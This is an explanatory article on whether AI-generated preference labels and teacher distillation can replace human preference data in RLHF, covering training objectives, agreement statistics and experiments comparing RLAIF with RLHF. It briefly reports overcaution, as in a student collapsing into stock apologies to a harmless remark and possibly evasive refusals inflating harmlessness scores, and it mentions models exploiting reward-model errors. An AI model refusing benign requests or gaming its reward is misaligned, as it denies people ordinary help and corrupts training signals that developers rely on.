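# AI feedback and teacher distillation as substitutes for human preference data

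## What does human preference data do in RLHF, and what can replace it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. OpenAI used it to turn models that merely continue a text into models that follow instructions, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The method is expensive because people have to judge a very large number of answers, so developers have looked for substitutes. Some have an AI model make the comparisons, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Others drop the comparisons and train the model to copy a stronger model's answers. Both substitutes have often produced models about as good as those trained with RLHF, at least by the tests in use. These results bear on why RLHF works, which is far from settled. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning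 from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes that the biggest question about RLHF is what it offers a model, and that this is still hard to answer.

### The standard pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model uses the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far in a text to assign a probability to each possible next token. Engineers adjust the model's parameters over a huge body of text so that the tokens that actually come next get high probability. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model straight out of pretraining, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor, a senator, an executive order and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, including RLHF, names Bush,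 gives his dates in office and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that work. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

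where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the set of prompts with their written answers and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss falls as the written answers become more probable. It has no term for how good an answer is, so the model learns to imitate a mediocre demonstration along with an excellent one.

Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The next stage therefore collects preference labels, each a record of which of two answers to a prompt somebody judged better. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another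 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the reader should check. The person preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether they liked the correct name, the caution or the length.

A reward model turns such labels into scores. Engineers commonly take a language model, remove its final layer and fit one that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

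$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". A gap of zero in reward gives a 50% chance of preference, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The reward model learns by making the observed choices probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_p}\big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\big],$$

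with $\mathcal{D}_p$ the set of preference labels. Only the difference between two rewards enters $P$. Adding ten to every score for a prompt would change nothing, so the labels can say which answer is better but never that an answer is good.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the parameters towards higher scores. The objective is

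$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts without labels, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model after SFT, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Without that penalty, the model could drift into odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. No one judges outputs at this stage, so the labelers' judgments affect it only through $r_\phi$.

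Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what is left into the Bradley-Terry loss yields

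$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_p}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the model's probabilities before training. Preference tuning includes both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

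### The gain to be explained

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this pipeline standard and still gives the clearest statement of the gain. The researchers started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote SFT demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They mixed some pretraining text into the PPO stage to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tasks, and called the result InstructGPT.

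Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. But the 85% figure includes the effects of both demonstrations and comparisons. The win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was 73.4 ± 2%, isolates the effect of the preference stage.

In the same work, adding well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71 ± 4%, which suggests that GPT-3 could already do part of what the training achieved. The researchers picked those examples by reward-model score, though, so the labels still played some part. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models fitted to four groups of labelers predicted the choices of a fifth with 69.6%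 accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers in the training set. The similar preferences and accuracies suggest that the labels mostly reflected a shared standard, which a model might also have learned from its pretraining text. The new labelers came from the same vendors, however, which limits how widely we can assume the standard is shared.

Preference tuning has since become one of several training stages. Lambert describes current practice as SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks results such as the answer to a math problem. He says preference tuning mainly helps models match a desired style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He also recalls that many developers in 2023 thought instruction tuning alone would be enough, and argues that later work contradicted this view.

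### Two substitutions and three roles

A developer who wants to spare the human labelers can do it at two points in the pipeline.

An AI model can compare the answers in place of human annotators. In the formulas, this changes only who decides which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$; the losses stay the same. Alternatively, a stronger model can write the answers in $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and training stops after SFT. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation, and it needs no preference labels or reward.

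In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) name the roles that models play in such experiments. The student is the model being trained, the teacher writes answers for the student to copy, the critic supplies preference labels or scores, and the evaluator tests the trained student. In several of their experiments, GPT-4 is teacher, critic and evaluator. It writes the answers that the student imitates, picks the better of two answers to make training labels, and judges whether the student's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model on 805 test instructions. They used the same prompt template for the training labels and the test. Similarly, for InstructGPT, the same pool of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and did the main evaluation.

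A student model can score well by learning the evaluator's preferences when the evaluator is also the critic, or by imitating the evaluator's style when the evaluator is also the teacher. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model as critic and evaluator to give AI feedback its best chance, which is reasonable for their purpose. However, a high score in such a test shows success by GPT-4's standard, and whether people would agree has to be measured separately.

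A training run can also combine the two substitutes. In their AI-feedback runs, Sharma and colleagues built each preference pair from one teacher answer and one student answer, because this produced better students than pairing two student answers. The student is then trained on the teacher's text as well as the critic's judgments, so its improvement can't be attributed to the judgments alone.

### Four explanations

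One explanation of why RLHF works is that human labels tell the model what people want, which it could not learn otherwise. If so, how replaceable the labels are depends on what they convey. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who made it. InstructGPT's labelers seem mostly to have had the first role, since the researchers screened them, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. An AI critic with good instructions might well do that job. It could also give evidence about a community, if its account were accurate. But it could not replace a representative group's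 authority, even if it predicted the group's decision perfectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the preferences encoded by AI labels trace back to whatever did the labelling rather than to a sample of people.

The gain from preference tuning may come from learning from ranked answers, regardless of who ranks them. SFT raises the probability of given text token by token, while preference tuning works on whole answers and also shows the student what to avoid, which demonstrations don't. If this explains the gain, a competent AI critic should work as well as a person.

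*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the training procedure matters, beyond the information in the labels. Training with a reward model and answers sampled from the student usually beats training on the labels directly, even though the reward model can only lose information from the labels and the sampled answers contain no new human judgements. The researchers tested this on a summarisation task with small open models, keeping the starting model, the labels and the optimiser (DPO) the same. They trained one set of models directly on the labelled pairs. For the other, they fitted a reward model to those pairs, sampled 25 answers per prompt, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The second approach produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, and a round of it improved even a model that had already been through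 DPO on the same labels. The explanation they find best supported is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the model gains more from the same labels when it first learns to judge. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the writer picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of equal size. Both sets of models learned from comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons beat good demonstrations.

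Sharma and colleagues conjecture that, with human data, RLHF works because it moves the model towards better answers than its fine-tuning data contained. Contractors who write answers at scale have little incentive to make them long and insightful, and often lack the knowledge to do so, but they may well prefer a detailed answer when they see one. Preference labels would then favour better answers than the demonstrations, and InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over its SFT version would partly reflect how far the demonstrations fell short. The conjecture also implies that a student model with excellent answers to copy has little to gain from preference labels.

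**Elicitation.** On the fourth account, a small signal brings out abilities and norms that the model already learned in pretraining. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) examines the hardest case, in which a model improves by training on its own judgements. A developer gives the model a constitution, a written list of principles such as "choose the less harmful response", and the model uses it to compare its own answers. This raises the question of why the model wrote harmful answers if it could recognise them, and how its judgements could help if it couldn't.

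Young's answer is that knowing and doing come apart. In his mathematical model each answer has an internal representation, a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, and true safety corresponds to one direction $v^*$ in that space. Left to itself the model favours answers along a direction $w$, which pretraining shaped for predicting all kinds of text and which therefore points only slightly towards safety. The constitution activates another direction, $v_c$. Training on the resulting labels moves the model from $w$ to $w + \lambda v_c$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$, and for small steps safety improves exactly when

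$$\langle \Sigma_w v_c,\, v^* \rangle > 0,$$

that is, when the constitution's direction, adjusted by the spread $\Sigma_w$ of the base model's representations, points the same way as real safety. In a two-dimensional example with $v^* = (1, 0)$, $w = (0.1, 0.995)$ and $v_c = (0.95, 0.31)$, one unit of training lifts the match with $v^*$ from 0.1 to about 0.63. A hostile constitution with $v_c = (-0.8, 0.6)$ drags it down to about −0.40. There is also a ceiling: no constitution can bring out values that the representations do not encode.

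This argument is theoretical and assumes, as its central premise, that a constitution draws on the model's grasp of values much better than ordinary writing does. Lambert supports a broader elicitation view with OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed mainly its post-training. Those changes went beyond preference labels, so the gain is weak evidence about the labels in particular. Lambert expects the view to hold for light training recipes but not for frontier models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computation.

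The four accounts answer partly different questions, and all of them can be true of one training run. A labeler who prefers the cautious answer about the South African president may be telling the model something new about what people want (new information), while also showing it what to avoid (comparison). The preferred answer may be better than any demonstration in the data (better answers), and the model may have been able to write it since pretraining (elicitation). Taken alone, however, the accounts predict different results when a substitute replaces human preference data.

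| Explanation | An AI critic supplies the preference labels | The student copies a strong teacher, with no comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Falls short wherever the critic lacks what people would have told it | Falls short unless the teacher's answers already carry that information |
| Comparison | Works about as well, if the critic ranks competently | Falls short of preference tuning, even with good answers |
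| Better answers | Works if the labelled pairs include better answers than the SFT data and the critic can spot them | Works as well or better, and later preference tuning adds little |
| Elicitation | Works, up to the limit of what the student learned in pretraining | Works with few examples, and the base model matters more than the teacher |

The first row is the hardest to test. The test must exclude the information that human feedback provides, but critics and teachers such as GPT-4 were themselves trained on human feedback and may already contain that information.

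### "Not necessary" and "not the cause"

If an AI critic replaces the human labelers and the student scores just as well, human labels were not necessary for that score with that base model, those prompts, that critic and that evaluator. The labels may still have contributed something particular when they were used, because human labels and AI feedback can each be sufficient to produce the same score.

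Suppose two runs train a student model to caution that its facts may be out of date, one using human preference labels and the other using labels from a GPT-4 critic. If the student learns from the labels that people like this caution, the new-information explanation is correct for both runs, because GPT-4 picked up the same preference in its own training and passes it on through its labels. But the student may have already learned what people like, in which case any consistent training signal would have brought out the behaviour and elicitation explains both runs. The scores could be exactly the same in either case. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments that change the labels and hold everything else fixed, for instance by training only on pairs where people and the critic disagree and measuring which behaviour changes.

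Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their findings about AI feedback to RLHF with human data, where people write the demonstrations and those demonstrations may be the weak part. Developers today can train a student model on the outputs of GPT-4 or a much stronger model. The InstructGPT team had no such teacher in early 2022, so later success with one doesn't show that the team could have done without its 40 contractors.

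Failures also need careful interpretation. If a student does worse with AI labels than with human labels, the AI labels may lack information that the human labels contain, or the critic may have been bad at comparing answers, in which case a better critic would close the gap.

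## How often do AI labels agree with human ones, and what does agreement show?

If an AI critic always chose the same answer as a human labeler, replacing the labeler wouldn't change the training data. In the best-known experiments, critics and people chose the same answer about 70 to 80% of the time. On summaries, two people agree with each other about as often. How strongly these figures suggest that the two kinds of label are interchangeable depends on what causes the disagreements.

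### How a critic produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. The AI labels came from PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023 that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. The models relabelled pairs that people had already judged, taken from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit post summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of conversational replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

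The prompt opens with a preamble that describes the task. The short version asks which summary is better. The long one resembles the instructions that human raters get, and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers can then add a few examples of pairs with the right choice marked. Next comes the pair to be labelled, and the prompt breaks off at "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the critic assigns to those two tokens, and compute

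$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}.$$

The label is therefore a pair of fractions, such as 0.6 and 0.4, which shows how close the judgment was. The reward model trains on these fractions.

In a variant, the critic first writes out its reasoning, which the researchers paste into the prompt before reading the two probabilities as before. The reasoning can be wrong. In one case the critic rejected a summary for claiming that the poster's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Agreement rates count only the final choice, so a correct choice counts even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

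The order of the summaries also affects which one the model chooses. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first position. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. To cancel this effect, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Suppose a model gives summary A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, which slightly favors A. A model that responded only to position might give 0.80 and then 0.20, which averages to 0.50, so the label favors neither summary instead of depending on which came first.

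### Agreement in the original experiments

Lee and colleagues then counted how often the critic and the human labeler chose the same answer. Guessing between the two answers would match the human's choice 50% of the time.

| Task | Basic prompt | Best prompt | What the best prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 76.1% | 78.0% | Detailed preamble and reasoning |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 69.1% | Reasoning |
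| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 72.1% | Two worked examples |

Prompting made little difference to agreement with human labels, and examples sometimes lowered it. With the detailed preamble and eight examples, agreement on summarisation fell to 69.8%. The critic's size mattered much more. On summaries, the large model reached 78.0% agreement, the next size down 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite an estimate by the summary dataset's creators that two people agree on 73–77% of its pairs. The critic's agreement rate is slightly higher, but this probably overstates how well it does relative to a second person. The researchers kept only summary pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident, while the 73–77% describes the dataset in general, and people probably agree more often on clear cases. Agreement was lower on the dialogue tasks, where the researchers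 applied no such filter, and they gave no human agreement rate for those tasks.

### Agreement with current models

PaLM 2 is now several generations old. Lambert says models first became able to judge answers robustly with GPT-4's class, which came after the models many early pipelines used. Most of the recent measurements come from models used as evaluators, but a critic needs the same skill.

The highest agreement rates come from questions of fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sorted four leading models' answers to a factual recall test into three categories and gave the same verdict on 90 to 93% of them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether responses showed a specific kind of undesirable behaviour, and the AI evaluator matched them 86.7% of the time, about as consistently as they matched each other.

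Agreement is lower on open-ended preferences. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a test in which three experts compared research plans in each of 100 cases. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. These rates are no higher than PaLM 2's on summaries. The tasks are too different for this to show a lack of progress, but it does suggest that better models have not eliminated disagreement over preferences.

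Those two percentages look alike and conceal a difference. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if each rater kept their overall proportions of verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa of 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.27, because more of Gemini's agreement could have come from both sides favouring the same kind of plan most of the time. An extreme case occurs in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026). An AI evaluator agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. It had marked all 105 as faithful, and so missed every one of the three inaccuracies. Its kappa works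 out at exactly zero.

Agreement between models and experts varies in professional work. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts and several models marked which criteria each response met on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.605, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. But experts had already written down what a good answer contains, which is probably the hardest part of judging one. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), open models judged whether extracted passages adequately explained the outcome of human rights cases. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

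### From one person to a consensus

Agreement with one labeler has an awkward property: it counts the labeler's slips against the critic. We can try to correct for this. Suppose that each pair has a consensus answer, the one that most of a large group of raters would choose. Each person matches the consensus with probability $q$, and people err independently. Two people agree when both match it or both miss it. If they agree 75% of the time, then

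$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.75, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.5}}{2} \approx 0.85.$$

Now let the AI match the consensus with probability $a$, again with independent errors. If it agrees with one person 78% of the time,

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q) = 0.78, \qquad a = \frac{0.78-(1-q)}{2q-1} \approx 0.90.$$

On these assumptions, the AI matches the consensus more often than a typical person does. Even a critic that always matched the consensus would agree with one person only 85% of the time, so the AI's 78% should be compared with a maximum of 85%.

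However, this conclusion depends on the choice of pairs, because the formula puts the AI ahead of a person whenever the AI agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. If people agreed on, say, 85% of the high-confidence summary pairs, $q$ would rise to 0.92, $a$ would fall to 0.83, and the person would be ahead.

Comparing a model with the average of several people can also mislead. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional-support replies. Their ratings of one quality, how far a reply endorses the user's view, agreed at a kappa of only 0.40, while two AI evaluators agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The researchers caution against concluding that the models were better raters. Averaging removes some of each expert's variation, so the average is easier to agree with than either expert alone.

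### When errors are shared

The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors and the person's are independent, meaning that once the right answer is known, the AI's verdict carries no further information about the person's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction, which allows for a rater that accepts bad answers and rejects good ones at different rates, but it makes the same assumption.

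The AI and the person might instead both be biased toward the longer summary, and so often disagree with the consensus on the same pairs. If the person still matches the consensus on 85% of pairs and the AI still agrees with the person on 78%, 1,000 pairs might divide as the table shows.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the consensus | 765 | 700 |
| Both miss it | 15 | 80 |
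| Only the person matches it | 89 | 154 |
| Only the AI matches it | 131 | 66 |
| AI's total matches | 896 (90%) | 766 (77%) |

The agreement rate is 78% in both columns, yet in the second the AI is clearly worse than the person. If two people also make mistakes on the same pairs, the 85% is too high as well. A larger panel judging the 220 pairs on which the AI and the person disagree would side with the AI on about 60% of them in the first column and 30% in the second. Relabelling the disagreements is therefore much more informative than measuring agreement on more pairs.

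People and models probably have trouble with the same items. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "hard to say" more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people also disagreed more often on answers where two AI evaluators disagreed. Some pairs are hard, and there may be no human consensus on them. For example, people would agree 75% of the time if they all agreed on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half, but there would be no consensus to match on the second half.

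Adding more critics helps less than one might hope, because their errors coincide too. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes are worth about

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even across companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine models were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Part of this may again come from hard items, as the researchers acknowledge in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), where 32 models all departed from the human reference label on the same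 38 items in one dataset. For the research plans, a majority vote of three AI judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less than GPT-5-Thinking alone.

Asking one critic repeatedly doesn't help much either. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 chains of reasoning per pair and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports strong correlations between repeated judgements of the same item in seven open models, which likely explains why averaging didn't help.

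### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data is the reverse. Noise means random errors, such as a tired labeler clicking the wrong button, while bias means consistent errors in one direction, such as favoring longer answers.

An agreement rate counts random and systematic errors alike, but more data removes only the random ones. If each person matches the consensus 85% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three people matches it about 94% of the time, and the majority of five about 97%. A critic that misses the consensus on a tenth of pairs because it always prefers the longer answer in those pairs will still miss them after a thousand repetitions. Even with one label per pair, a reward model gets some of the benefit of a majority vote, because it fits many similar pairs at once and random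 mistakes tend to cancel out. But it can also learn the critic's preference for longer answers, and reinforcement learning then pushes the student towards longer answers wherever that preference applies.

Developers can therefore reduce noise by paying for more labels, though Lambert estimated in 2026 that each human comparison costs a dollar or more, against less than a cent for an AI one. To find bias, they need to check the labels against a reference. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate a model's accuracy and identify the mistakes it shares with others. In the research-plan experiment, such a check showed that the AI judges were biased toward failing plans. When experts found that a plan failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time, but they also failed plans that the experts had passed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language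 Models* (2025) reports that AI judges also accepted wrong answers that matched their own, which made weaker models look more accurate than they were.

Human labels can be systematically biased too. Lee and colleagues note that length can sway human raters, and when most people share a bias, it becomes part of the consensus and more human labelling won't reveal it. AI labels can also be noisy. In the legal study, the expert's judgements were stable, while the models often contradicted one another on the same document. Position bias is a large systematic error, but developers can easily cancel it because they know its form, so biases that nobody has thought to look for are a more serious problem.

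### Useful training from labels that disagree with people

There is only weak evidence that higher agreement reliably produces better students, which makes agreement a doubtful test of a critic. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers that differed only in the prompt used to generate their AI labels. One set of labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%, and people preferred the second summariser's output in 59% of comparisons. But the second summariser's reward model predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than the first's, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Across all three tasks, reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 2 to 8 percentage points, although the students trained with AI labels did about as well or better.

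In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built their own version of RLAIF, using Meta's LLaMA models without instruction tuning as critics. They tested the resulting preference models on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. With the 7-billion-parameter critic, the preference model agreed with people 35.6% of the time on harmlessness and 60.6% on helpfulness. With the 30-billion-parameter critic, the figures were 45.7% and 66.2%. Both harmlessness figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

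Training on the smaller critic's harmlessness labels worked poorly, as expected. Training on the larger critic's labels still produced a student that the researchers judged reasonably good at avoiding harmful replies, based on sample outputs and indirect comparisons. Their own method, RLCD, uses no critic. It prompts a model for one harmless and one harmful reply and labels the first as preferred. People compared the student from the 30-billion-parameter version of RLCD with other models, giving each pair scores that added up to nine. It scored 5.59 to 3.41 against the untrained model, but only 4.71 to 4.29 against the RLAIF student, so the RLAIF student was probably better than the untrained model too.

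When the smaller model generated the pairs, RLCD's preference model agreed with people on harmlessness only 52.4% of the time, barely above chance. People still rated the RLCD student's replies as less harmful than the untrained model's, by 5.44 to 3.56.

Yang and colleagues suggest several causes for the low agreement. The instructions for judging harmlessness also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with it. A small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the more harmful one. The human labels may also contain errors or biases. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the larger critic's agreement with human judgements of harmlessness rose from 45.7% to 57.0%, but the student trained on its labels collapsed into a stock apology. Told that someone had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and replied that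 it wasn't sure how to help. GPT-4 rated this student as more harmless but less helpful than RLCD's.

This may be partly because agreement and training depend on different answers. A test set weighs every pair equally, including pairs in which both replies are slightly bad. Reinforcement learning depends on how the reward model scores the answers the student actually produces, which change during training. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a reward model can therefore predict held-out choices well and still fail on the unusual answers that optimisation leads the student to produce. Conversely, a preference model that can't rank two mildly harmful replies might still score a clear refusal above detailed criminal advice, and that could be enough to make the student less harmful. On the elicitation account, training needs little more than a push in roughly the right direction, so it can work even if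 agreement on difficult pairs is near chance.

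## Does a model trained on AI labels match one trained on human labels?

The most direct test keeps the pairs of answers the same and changes who chooses between them. When Lee and colleagues did this, people liked the models trained on AI labels and human labels equally well. In an earlier experiment, AI labels produced only about half the improvement that human labels did. In a newer one, the result depended on whether the researchers first corrected likely mistakes in the human labels.

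### One set of pairs, two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the student and the largest as the critic. For summarisation, they first fine-tuned the student on Reddit posts and their summaries. For dialogue, they used a version that had already been instruction-tuned. For each task, they then trained two reward models on the same pairs, one with the original human labels and the other with the critic's. The pairs came from datasets of about 92,000 summary pairs and over 40,000 pairs for each kind of dialogue. Each reward model then provided the rewards for a separate reinforcement learning run, and both runs for a task started from the same SFT model.

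For summaries and helpfulness, human raters ranked several trained student models' answers to the same prompt, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. Three raters judged each item.

| Task | Comparison | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
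| | RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| | RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmlessness | SFT replies rated harmless | 64% | 64% |
| | RLHF replies rated harmless | 76% | 78% |
| | RLAIF replies rated harmless | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpfulness, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two are equal. With 500 independent comparisons, for example, a measured win rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 54%. Results also varied between evaluation sessions. A student trained on labels from the same prompt beat SFT 71% of the time in one comparison and 67% in another, so a gap of one or two points is too small to interpret.

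Raters also preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to the ones that came with the Reddit posts 79% of the time, and the RLHF student's 80% of the time. The Reddit summaries were the demonstrations for SFT, so SFT's training data left a lot of room for improvement, which fits the better-answers explanation.

Length accounts for much of the improvement on summaries. The RLAIF student's summaries averaged 164 characters and the RLHF student's 161, against 132 for SFT. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. RLAIF's win rate over SFT fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. The correction may go too far, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. Still, both students' summaries were longer than SFT's by almost the same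 amount, so length does little to explain why the two students tied.

The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose comparisons come from votes on Reddit comments. RLAIF and RLHF tied here as well, but neither meaningfully improved on SFT after the length correction, so the tie doesn't show that one is a good replacement for the other.

### The harmlessness result and the limits of the control

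The AI labels' clear win on harmlessness is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues gave the critic two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware, each with the more harmful reply marked. The critic may have applied that standard more consistently than the human labelers applied theirs. Or the RLAIF student may have become more evasive. Raters marked only whether a reply was harmful, so a student that refused every request would score close to 100%.

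The two runs differed in more than the labeler. The critic's fractional labels recorded how close each choice was, which gave the AI-trained reward model more to learn from in each pair. For summaries, the human-label reward model started from the pretrained model and the AI-label one from the SFT model, because each predicted held-out human preferences slightly better that way. To help choose each student's final version, the researchers also had a language model compare candidates from its run with the SFT model. Even the RLHF student was therefore selected partly by AI, which may have made the two students more alike. None of these differences looks large enough to produce the tie on its own, but they make it less exact than it appears from the numbers.

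### Improvement without a stronger critic

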